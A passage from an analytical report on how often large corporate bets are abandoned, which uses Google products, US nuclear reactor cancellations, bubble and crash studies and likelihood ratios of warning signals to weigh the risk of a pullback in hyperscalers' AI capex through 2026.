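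The checking date mattered just as much. If Branwen had set the deadline a year later, after Google had announced the end of the consumer version of Google+, and had counted both Google+ and Glass as closed, the model and the personal forecasts would both have scored about 0.12.

### American nuclear reactor orders

Reactors are closer in size to a large corporate bet. American utilities ordered more than 250 of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, and from 1972 they cancelled many before completion. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the Energy Information Administration, the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, counts a unit as cancelled only if a utility ordered the reactor and its steam equipment and later decided not to finish it. This definition is stricter than most. It excludes plants that utilities had only announced, because announcing one cost almost nothing.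 It also excludes plants for which utilities had only applied for a construction permit, which carried a fee of $125,000.

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 of the 251 nuclear units they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. A revised list in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, which runs to 2003, has 259 orders and 124 cancellations, or 48%. Another 132 units received full operating licences. The remaining three were unfinished, with work stopped indefinitely, so those three are censored cases.

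The rate falls sharply if the count starts at a later stage:

| Stage reached | Units | Cancelled afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 259 | 124 | 48% |
| Received a construction permit | 177 | 42 | 24% |
| Building under way | About 165 | About 30 | About 18% |

The 42 comes from subtracting the 132 licensed units and the three stalled ones from the 177 with permits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* gives a similar number, 40. The last row is an estimate. Utilities had not started building 12 of the 30 permitted units they cancelled by 1982, and the estimate assumes they had started building every permitted unit they cancelled later. On these figures, utilities had begun building about a quarter of the units they cancelled, and at most a third. The trade magazine POWER (2018) puts the share at nearly half, which the official records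 don't support.

A forecaster who applied the 48% to a half-built reactor would therefore have overstated the risk more than twofold. Utilities had more to lose by stopping once they had started building, and they had already dropped many of their weakest projects. Still, a large investment did not guarantee that a reactor would be finished. In June 1982 one reactor at Hartsville, Tennessee, was 44% complete and had cost $900 million to $1 billion. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, cancelled it two years later.

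The Energy Information Administration had named that reactor among 18 unfinished units it considered vulnerable to cancellation. It chose most of them because they were less than about 20% complete, and the others because their owners had money problems or now expected much less demand. Utilities later cancelled at least 13 of the 18, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list. They also cancelled at least seven units outside the 18, including two at Midland, Michigan.

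The annual figures can also be used to estimate the hazard rate, which is each year's cancellations divided by the units on order but not yet licensed when the year began. Utilities cancelled no units before 1972, so an estimate made in 1971 from the industry's first 18 years would have put the risk at zero. From 1972 to 1982 the hazard rate averaged about 7% a year, but it was zero in 1973 and 20% in 1982, when utilities cancelled 18 of 89 units.

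Later orders were also more likely to be cancelled. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, according to the American Physical Society. There were 41 of these, which leaves 83 cancellations among the 218 reactors ordered earlier, or 38%. Companies that ordered near the end of the boom had the least time to build before conditions changed.

Utilities most often blamed lower forecasts of electricity use, which they cited for 52 of the first 100 cancellations. They cited trouble raising money for 44, changing regulations for 38 and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage for 18. State authorities blocked another six. The numbers add up to more than 100 because utilities gave several reasons for many units. Companies have an incentive to blame regulators or the economy instead of their own planning.

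The demand explanation is at least consistent with the industry's forecasts. Until 1972 utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, enough to double it in ten years. By the early 1980s they expected 1.8–4.2%, depending on the region. At 3%, demand grows by about a third in ten years. As in the fibre boom, demand kept growing, but by far less than the builders had planned for.

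Delays made these mistakes more expensive. The average construction time rose from 7 years for reactors licensed for construction in 1965–1970 to 11 years for those licensed in 1973–1977, according to an Energy Information Administration article. A utility had to predict demand more than a decade ahead and paid interest on its spending until the plant opened.

The 48% is hard to apply elsewhere, partly because utilities could pass on much of the cost of cancelling. They usually recovered their spending from customers over about ten years and deducted the loss from their taxes, which left shareholders with about 25–32% of the cost. Companies whose shareholders bear more of the loss may be slower to cancel. The sample also contains fewer independent decisions than its size suggests, because the first 100 cancelled units were at only 56 sites and the utilities were all reacting to the same slowdown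 in demand.

### Fifty-eight innovations and the conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch took their 58 innovations from research on long economic cycles, where the innovations had been chosen for their economic importance. For each one, they read histories and newspapers of the time to learn what investors believed and whether investors could buy shares. Where an early industry had no stock index, they reconstructed prices from old newspapers.

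They call a large rise and fall in share prices a boom and bust. They call it a bubble only if many inexperienced investors were arriving at the time and a recognisable story was drawing them in. They then identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows which companies will profit from the technology, or how.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
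- A simple story persuades many people that it will succeed.
- Inexperienced investors can easily buy in.

Charles Brush's electric lighting system reached both Cleveland and London, but only London had a bubble in 1882. In Cleveland, Brush raised money from wealthy local businessmen, who mostly held on to their shares. In London, small investors could buy shares in lighting companies and pay for them up to two weeks later. This difference in access to shares probably mattered, but comparing two cities can't rule out other causes.

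The method is partly circular. Inexperienced investors and a persuasive story are two of the four proposed causes of a bubble, but they are also part of its definition, so some of the connection follows from the definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch also tested their theory on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays. That test reduces the risk that they fitted the theory too closely to the original 58, but the causes and the definition still overlap.

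In October 2025 Goldfarb used the four conditions to rate AI on a scale from 0 to 8 and gave it the full 8. The high marks for uncertainty and a persuasive story are easy to defend, but full marks for pure plays are more debatable. CoreWeave is a pure play, but hyperscalers supply most of the money, and their share prices also depend on advertising, shopping or ordinary cloud services.

To convert even a perfect score into a probability, a forecaster would need to know what fraction of earlier technologies with the same score had bubbles. The score also gives no date, and a bubble in AI shares could burst without AI spending falling by any particular amount.

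### Share prices after a sharp rise

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) used fixed numerical rules, so its results are easier to turn into odds. It tested the economist Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. The study searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. To exclude recoveries from a slump, it also required a rise of at least 50% over five years. It defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

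They found 40 such rises, 21 of which ended in a crash. They repeated the search in other countries, mostly with data from 1996 onwards, and found 107 rises, 53 of which ended in a crash. The table shows how the chance of a crash changed with the size of the rise.

| Rise over the previous two years | Crash rate, United States | Crash rate, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all periods | 14% | 24% |
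| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A doubling relative to the market raised the risk of a crash in an American industry almost fourfold. Volatile industries are more likely to have both large rises and large falls, but allowing for past volatility weakened the relationship only slightly.

But Fama was right about average returns. After an industry's shares had doubled, they returned about 0% on average over the next two years, the same as the market. The 19 industries that did not crash gained 46% on average, which offset the losses in the others. In the industries that did crash, prices first rose another 30% on average and took about half a year to peak. German technology shares kept rising for 23 months. A forecaster can therefore say that a crash has become much more likely but have little idea when it will begin.

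The American sample is also small. If the 40 rises were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. But four belonged to the dot-com boom and several others to the boom of the late 1920s, so they were not independent. The foreign cases overlap too, because technology shares rose in many countries at once. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for some of this clustering in their statistical tests, but that doesn't increase the number of separate booms.

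### Which samples measure abandonment

Only the Google and reactor samples measure abandonment. Their hazard rates, about 8.6% and 7% a year, are close to each other and to the 6% for the robotaxi sponsors. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the reactor rate ranged from 0% to 20% in different years. Most of the Google products were also too small to count as bets. The reactors were large enough, but their industry had unusual rules about who paid for failure.

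The other two samples measure share prices, which can be misleading as evidence that a bet was abandoned. For example, Goldfarb and Kirsch report that shares in the American Bell Telephone Company rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. The 104% rise and 49% fall meet the basic thresholds that Greenwood and colleagues set for a boom and a crash. Yet Bell kept its business, and its shares recovered to $200–230 later in the decade. Goldfarb and Kirsch are unsure whether to call the episode a bubble.

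More recent cases differ just as much. Meta cut its capex only slightly after its shares collapsed in 2022, and Apple cancelled its car although its shares had not crashed. The fibre companies cut capex deeply after their shares crashed, because many of them needed investors' money to keep building. A share crash is therefore most informative about spending when the company depends on outside finance.

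| Sample | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 Google products, to 2013 | Abandonment | 35% closed; about 8.6% a year | One company, and mostly small software products |
| 259 US reactor orders, 1953–2003 | Abandonment | 48% cancelled; about 7% a year in 1972–1982 | Utilities faced the same shocks and passed on much of the cost |
| 58 innovations, 1850–1970 | Share prices | Four conditions that make a bubble more likely | Two of the conditions are also part of the definition |
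| 40 sharp rises in US industry share prices, 1928–2012 | Share prices | 53% crashed within two years | Several cases belong to the same few booms |

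## Which signals came before abandonment

A hazard rate of 6–9% a year describes an average bet. A missed sales target, a fatal crash or a new chief executive may raise that rate for a particular company. To find out whether they do, and by how much, we need to look for the same events in bets that sponsors kept as well as in those they abandoned.

### Seven signals in eleven bets

The table lists seven abandoned bets, then four that their sponsors kept. Each cell gives the year the signal first appeared. A dash means the case histories above contain no clear example, though the signal may still have occurred.

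| Bet | Missed target | Budget cut | Chief executive left | Rival project | Retreat to professional users | Accident or regulation | Outside money lost | First signal to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass | – | – | 2015 | – | 2015 | – | – | 8 years |
| Segway | 2002 | – | – | – | 2006 | 2003 | – | 7 years |
| Uber's ATG | – | – | 2017 | – | – | 2018 | – | 3½ years |
| Ford's Argo | 2021 | – | 2017 | At exit | – | – | 2022 | 5½ years |
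| Apple's car | Undated | – | – | At exit | – | – | – | Unknown |
| GM's Cruise | 2019 | 2024 | – | At exit | – | 2023 | 2022 | 5 years |
| IBM's Watson Health | 2016 | – | 2020 | – | – | – | – | 5 years |
| Meta's Reality Labs | 2022 | 2024 | – | 2026 | – | – | – | Kept, 4 years on |
| Alphabet's Waymo | 2026 | – | 2011 | – | – | 2026 | – | Kept, 15 years on |
| Amazon's AWS | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Kept, no signal |
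| Microsoft's Xbox | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Kept, no signal |

Several entries depend on judgement. A target can be for sales, users or a launch date. Ford promised a robotaxi service by 2021, and Cruise planned one for 2019. Waymo will almost certainly miss its goals for the end of 2026. Watson Health's entry is the MD Anderson project, which doctors were still not using in 2016. Whether the Segway retreated to professional users is debatable, because Kamen had always meant to sell to institutions first.

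The third signal, loss of the internal sponsor, is hard to observe, so the table instead records whether the chief executive in charge when the bet began had since left that job. Travis Kalanick left it at Uber in 2017, and Ginni Rometty left it at IBM in 2020. At Google, Larry Page handed the job to Sundar Pichai in 2015. The self-driving project that became Waymo began under Eric Schmidt, who stepped down in 2011.

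The Segway's exit date is 2009, when Kamen sold the company, and Glass's is 2023, when Google stopped selling it. AWS counts only until 2015 and the Xbox only until 2008, when outsiders could see that each made a profit.

In the six abandoned bets with usable dates, the first signal came between three and a half and eight years before the exit, with a median of about five. That is too early to help with a forecast for the next year or two. Some of the first signals were also nearly meaningless when they appeared. Ford replaced its CEO, Mark Fields, three months after announcing its investment in Argo, then kept funding Argo for more than five years.

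Other signals came closer to abandonment. GM ended its funding of Cruise 14 months after the Cruise accident and less than five months after announcing that it was shelving Cruise's purpose-built robotaxi. Argo was struggling to find investors three months before it closed.

Ford, Apple and GM all moved people or money to other projects, but outsiders learned of this mainly from the exit announcements. Journalists could accurately report afterwards that the resources went to driver assistance or AI, but forecasters could not have used that information to predict the exits.

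### Judging a signal by its likelihood ratio

The usual measure of a signal's value is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of abandoned bets with the signal ÷ share of kept bets with the signal

A signal with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups and should not change a forecast. A ratio above 1 should raise the estimated chance of abandonment, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

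Accidents and regulation preceded three of the seven abandonments (43%) and affected one of the four kept bets (25%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

To apply the factor of 1.7, a forecaster first converts the base rate into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The robotaxi sponsors' hazard rate of 6% a year implies a 27% chance of abandonment within five years, or odds of 0.27 / 0.73 = 0.37. Multiplying these odds by 1.7 gives 0.63, which converts back to a probability of 0.63 / 1.63, or about 39%.

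The table leaves out the Xbox 360's faults because they were expensive rather than dangerous. That choice is debatable, since the faults cost Microsoft more than $1 billion and the table does count the Segway's recall. If the faults counted as an accident, two of the four kept bets would have the signal, and the ratio would fall to 0.43 / 0.50, or 0.86. The same accident would then lower the five-year forecast slightly, from 27% to 24%, instead of raising it.

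Small counts cause another problem when a signal never appears in one group. Two abandoned bets lost outside money and no kept bet did, so calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. An infinite ratio would imply that losing outside money makes abandonment certain, and four kept bets are too few to show that. A common fix is to add half a case with the signal and half a case without it to each group. The shares become 2.5/8 for abandoned bets and 0.5/5 for kept bets, a ratio of about 3.

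The choice of cases matters even more than the coding. AWS and the Xbox are in the table because they succeeded, and neither showed any of the signals, so including them halves every percentage for the kept bets. Without them, the ratio for missed targets falls from 1.4 to 0.7 and the ratio for a departed chief executive falls from 2.3 to 1.1. Hindsight also pushes the ratios up, since journalists search a failed project's history for early trouble more thoroughly than a successful one's.

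Forecasters should also avoid multiplying the ratios of signals that share a cause. Cruise's accident led to the pause in its operations, which helped cause the later cuts. Treating the accident and the cuts as independent evidence would count much of the same bad news twice.

### Why sponsors continue after bad news

Psychologists have studied a possible reason for the long gap between the first signal and the exit. In 1976 Barry Staw asked participants to play an executive at a struggling company that had money to develop either its consumer or its industrial products. Half chose which to fund, and the rest were told that someone else had chosen. Staw then showed all of them five years of results, in which the chosen products had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between consumer and industrial products.

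Participants gave far more money to the failing products if they had made the first choice themselves, which Staw called escalation of commitment. Who made that choice should be irrelevant, because it doesn't change the prospects of the two product lines.

Later experiments have not consistently found the effect. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original, in a study published in Economics and Business Review (2021). Their participants gave more to the products that were doing well, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. Staw had asked the people who made that choice to justify it in writing, but the Polish version left that step out. If the effect depends on having defended a decision, it could be stronger in executives who have promoted a bet in public for years.

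FORRT's database of replications lists that failure and a 2022 experiment with mixed results in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment.

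Real money may reverse the effect of past spending. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) found the usual sunk-cost bias when people answered questions about imaginary investments. When the same kind of decision affected participants' earnings, those who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue, possibly because they feared further losses. Managers fall between these two cases because they invest real money that mostly belongs to shareholders.

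*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), the broadest summary of the older research, is more favourable to Staw. It combined the results of more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already spent more money and time escalate more. But studies in this field commonly ask people about an imaginary company, and pooling the results doesn't remove that weakness.

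### Escalation in organisations

A company's decision to continue also involves boards, lenders and regulators. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, therefore studied one organisation, the Long Island Lighting Company, which announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, almost 70 times the estimate, without adjusting for inflation. The company then abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State, before the plant had begun operating.

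Ross and Staw took the Shoreham case as support for a theory that escalation develops in stages. The case shows how long a sponsor can continue with a project, but they chose it for its extreme history, so it can't show how common such escalation is.

Persistence can also be sensible. A sponsor that has spent $4 billion on a $5 billion plant should finish it if the plant will be worth more than the remaining $1 billion, even if the whole project was a mistake. This is one reason utilities were less likely to cancel reactors once building had started. An outsider who sees a company continue after bad news can't easily tell whether it is escalating its commitment to a bad project or finishing one that is worth more than its remaining cost.

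Venture capital is a better test because investors decide at each funding round whether to continue. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, analysed American venture capital firms' investments from 1989 to 2004. The firms became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they took part in, even though expected returns were declining. If this were because the companies that reached later rounds were better, expected returns should have held up.

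Guler attributes the pattern partly to politics inside venture capital firms and partly to pressure from co-investors and the institutions whose money the firms manage. Outside investors can therefore delay an exit as well as force one. McGrath, a management scholar who had long recommended closing projects that miss their goals, suspected that ordinary companies would be even worse at stopping than professional investors. That is plausible, but Guler's data cover only venture capital.

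### Past spending and new chief executives

The best recent evidence on companies comes from takeovers. The effect of past spending is hard to isolate because a company usually pays more for a business when it expects more from it, and that expectation would also make it keep the business longer. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) therefore studies purchases in which luck changed the price.

In some takeovers, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares, and the deal takes about 105 days on average to complete. If the stock market rises in the meantime, those shares are worth more, so the buyer pays more for the same business. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of market movements was 8.5 percentage points, or about $8 million on the median purchase of $99 million.

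Guenzel compared 279 businesses that buyers later sold with similar ones that they kept. When market movements happened to raise the purchase price by the amount studied, the rate at which buyers later sold the business fell by 8–9%. Market movements had no such effect when the contract fixed the price in dollars, so it is unlikely that a rising market affected the decision in some other way. The effect was stronger at companies with plenty of money than at those short of it.

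The effect is small for a forecaster. An 8–9% reduction would lower a hazard rate of 7% a year to about 6.4%. The effect could be larger for a multibillion-dollar bet, which involves far more past spending than an $8 million price rise, but Guenzel's data don't cover anything on that scale.

Guenzel's more useful result is that the effect of past spending fell by 30–50% once the chief executive who had made the purchase left. Weisbach (1995) had already found, in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, that companies were more likely to sell a failing acquisition when their management changed. The increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had resigned or had apparently retired at 65. A retirement at 65 is unlikely to be a response to the failing acquisition, so the change of leader itself probably matters. Pan, Wang and Weisbach also found that new chief executives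 get rid of poorly performing assets that their predecessors had been unwilling to give up.

Watson Health fits this research closely. IBM bought most of the business under Rometty and agreed to sell much of it 21 months after she stepped down as chief executive. But companies also abandon bets without changing leaders. Mary Barra ran GM both when it bought Cruise and when it ended the robotaxi programme, and Tim Cook ran Apple throughout its car project.

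### Which signals an outsider could have used

The ratios below come from the eleven bets. Where one group had no cases, the ratio includes the half-case adjustment.

| Signal | Abandoned | Kept | Likelihood ratio | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money lost | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 3.1 | Three months ahead at Argo, about two years or more at Cruise |
| Retreat to professional users | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 3.1 | Three to eight years ahead |
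| Chief executive left | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 2.3 | At once, but often years ahead of the exit |
| Accident or regulation | 3 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 1.7 | Usually within days or weeks |
| Missed target | 5 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 1.4 | Soon after the deadline, if the target was public |
| Budget cut | 1 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.6 | Late, because few companies publish a unit's budget |
| Rival project | 0 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.2 | Often only at the exit |

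Of the signals that came before abandonment, a change of chief executive has the strongest support, because the same pattern appears in larger samples as well as in these eleven bets. Its effect should be greatest when the bet is already doing badly, since Weisbach's result concerns failing acquisitions. Waymo has survived the departure of the chief executive under whom it began, but it also had growing use and new investors.

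The loss of outside money is the most useful signal when a sponsor can't fund a project itself. The fibre companies stopped building because their credit ran out. It is weaker evidence when the sponsor is rich. Ford could have kept funding Argo when the start-up failed to find investors, but chose not to. The failed search still gave outsiders information about how other investors valued the bet.

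A retreat to professional users has the same ratio as lost outside money, but deserves less confidence. Only two cases support it, Glass and the Segway, and coding the Segway differently would leave one. This signal also applies only to products that companies first hoped to sell to consumers, and both products stayed on sale for years after the retreat.

Missed targets and accidents do little to distinguish abandoned bets from continuing ones, although they are the easiest signals to see. The size of a miss may be more informative than the fact of one. The Segway sold about 6% of its planned first-year total, and Horizon Worlds reached less than half of its original goal for 2022. Waymo provides perhaps 55–70% of the million weekly rides it aimed for, after doubling its rides in less than a year. A company can miss an ambitious target while demand grows quickly, so a forecaster should look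 at use as well as the target.

The ratios for budget cuts and rival projects are too low to take at face value. The ratio for budget cuts implies that cutting a unit's budget makes its closure less likely, which would be odd. Companies can cut a unit's budget for years without disclosing it, while Meta publishes Reality Labs' losses every quarter, so the signal is easier to find for Reality Labs, a bet Meta has kept.

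With so few cases, even the better-supported ratios should change a forecast only modestly. For example, the arrival of a new chief executive at a company with a struggling bet has a ratio of 2.3. If a forecaster lowers that to 1.5 to allow for the way the cases were chosen, the signal raises a 27% chance of abandonment within five years to about 36%.

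## Frontier AI spending from 2022 to 2026, and how forecasts of it fared

Losing outside funding is a useful warning sign only at companies that need such funding. For years the hyperscalers didn't need it, because their existing businesses brought in more cash than they spent on data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, that was no longer true of most of them. Their capex in 2026 will be almost five times what it was in 2022, and it has grown much faster than analysts expected.

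### Capex since 2020

The investment company Vanguard publishes a consistent series for the hyperscalers.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual spending, but it must be an estimate because the year isn't over. It looks about right. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To meet their combined plans of $720–740 billion for the year, the four need to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third. Vanguard's total is presumably higher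 because it includes other companies, such as Oracle.

Total capex fell slightly in 2023. Anyone who had forecast that decline would have been right, but spending then grew fivefold in three years.

Other totals for 2026 run from under $600 billion to about $1 trillion because they cover different spending. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts with analysts' estimate of $794 billion for the American hyperscalers. It adds spending by private and foreign companies, then subtracts the hyperscalers' 2022 spending, assuming that nearly all the growth since then went to AI. The result is about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Goldman Sachs concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, but two checks, one using company profits and the other using government and trade statistics,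 gave similar totals.

The research firm TrendForce estimates capital spending by nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese, at $957 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

Capex figures also differ in whether they include leases. A company that signs a long lease on servers or a building commits to years of payments but pays little cash at the start. Fitzgerald includes such leases in Amazon's capex, while the research group Epoch AI leaves them out to compare cash spent with cash earned.

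### How the companies pay

Epoch AI compared capex with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Between spring 2023 and early 2026, the companies' capex grew by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. Capex as a share of cash flow therefore rose by a factor of 1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38 each year. At that rate, a company that spends 72% of its cash flow on capex will be spending all of it a year later. Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' combined capex would equal their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

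The companies' capex seems to have overtaken their cash flow about when the earlier trend implied it would. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reported at the end of October that the operations of the five biggest technology companies no longer brought in enough to cover their spending. The table lists third-quarter free cash flow for four companies, taken from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and the date at which each company's capex would have overtaken its cash flow on the earlier trend. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow.

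| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Crossover date on the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Together the four spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative much earlier than the trend implied, although a single quarter can mislead because cash flow varies with the season and one-off payments. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the quarter and built up a stock of TPUs, the AI chips it designs and now sells. But it would have been about $3.9 billion short even without the fine, and *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Alphabet's free cash flow for the previous quarter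 at −$5.9 billion.

Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies still generated a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the last twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They remain profitable. Alphabet, for example, spreads the cost of a server over six years in its accounts, so most of this year's spending hasn't yet reduced its profit.

The companies have covered the gap by borrowing and by selling shares. According to the investor Tunguz, hyperscalers issued an average of $20 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025, and were on course for $159 billion in 2026. Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. According to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026),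 Alphabet's capex in the third quarter equalled 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

Some of the commitments don't appear in capex yet. At the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including computing capacity, inventory and energy, and had another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that hadn't begun. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It has agreed to pay its share of that cost, about $8 billion, and then to rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so most of what it spends on the projects won't appear in its capex.

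### What AI brings in

Cloud revenue is growing quickly. In the third quarter AWS took in $46 billion, 39% more than a year before. Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to about $33 billion, and Google Cloud by 103% to about $31 billion. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion, and Google Cloud made $11.1 billion.

It's hard to tell how much of this is AI. In January, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that ordinary services such as web hosting probably still made up most of the big providers' cloud revenue. Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling chips. Microsoft has been more specific about its AI business, which has annualized revenue of $37 billion, up 123%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

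Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, but that figure isn't directly comparable with these. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at a fast-growing company it is higher than the past year's revenue. Adding it to cloud revenue would also count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay cloud companies for much of the computing power they use.

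A few such customers matter greatly to the neoclouds. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Those contracts presumably run for several years, but Anthropic will probably need to keep growing to pay for them.

Tunguz estimated earlier in 2026 that hyperscalers were spending twelve dollars on new capacity for every dollar they earned from AI. That ratio overstates the problem, since the equipment will earn money for years. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy calculated that new data centres would pay back their cost quickly at the prices and levels of use they saw in January. They worried more about the medium term, when owners will have to replace their chips and demand may disappoint. The research firm Gartner, however, expects AI data centre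 capex to far exceed revenue through 2030 (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). Both could be right, since fast-growing cloud companies pay for data centres well before they earn the money back.

### The strain of autumn 2026

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, just after it reported that cloud revenue had doubled. Search revenue had grown by only 12%, when analysts expected 15%, and investors disliked the negative cash flow. The technology analyst Luke Lango told clients that the negative cash flow was a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand. Investors reacted better to Microsoft, which still had cash to spare.

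Neoclouds had more trouble, because they have no advertising or software business to borrow against. Shares in CoreWeave and several competitors fell by double-digit percentages in October, after Gartner predicted that 80% of neoclouds would collapse by 2030 (Scott, 2026, *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030*). Lenders were also pulling back. AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*.

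Yet CoreWeave had more customers than it could serve. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, that it had an order backlog of about $132.5 billion, and that prices for its older chips rose 30–50% in one quarter. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. In mid-November, CoreWeave's shares were still down 23% for the year and Oracle's were down 34%.

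High borrowing costs help explain why shares fell even though data centres were full. By early December, some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 18%, compared with 5% for US government bonds, according to *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026). At 18%, every $1 billion of new debt would cost $180 million a year in interest, and CoreWeave sold $3 billion of shares instead.

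Bloomberg Intelligence then cut its forecast of neocloud infrastructure spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, to roughly $755 billion. That implies an earlier forecast of about $1.26 trillion ($755 billion / 0.6), so the cut removed some $500 billion, or about 11% of the $4.6 trillion that analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend over the same period. According to Prior, Bloomberg's analysts blamed financing and permits rather than weaker demand. That explanation is more reassuring about AI's usefulness than about spending, because a neocloud that can't borrow or build will spend less however many customers it has.

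Permits have become harder to get, partly because of local opposition. In July, worries about power costs and water led New York to impose a one-year moratorium on building large new data centres, the first by an American state. Masoni (2026), in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, cites an estimate from the firm Empirical Research that about 70% of projects face some resistance. The estimate doesn't distinguish petitions from lawsuits, so it is little help in predicting how many projects will fail.

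The clearest effect on the hyperscalers so far is delay. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft had not decided to invest less, so forecasters shouldn't count the reduction as a retreat.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of 2026 spending were too low, the early ones by a wide margin. The last column of the table gives the percentage by which the latest figure exceeds each forecast.

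| Date of forecast | Forecast for 2026 | Latest figure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Analysts: cloud capex up about 19% | Up 87% | 57% |
| October 2025 | Analysts: $97 billion at Meta | $135–145 billion | 44% |
| January 2026 | Analysts: about $485 billion of AI capex at the big cloud companies | About $730 billion | 51% |
| January 2026 | Four companies' own plans: about $640 billion | $720–740 billion | 14% |
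| July 2026 | Analysts: $187.8 billion at Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 6% |

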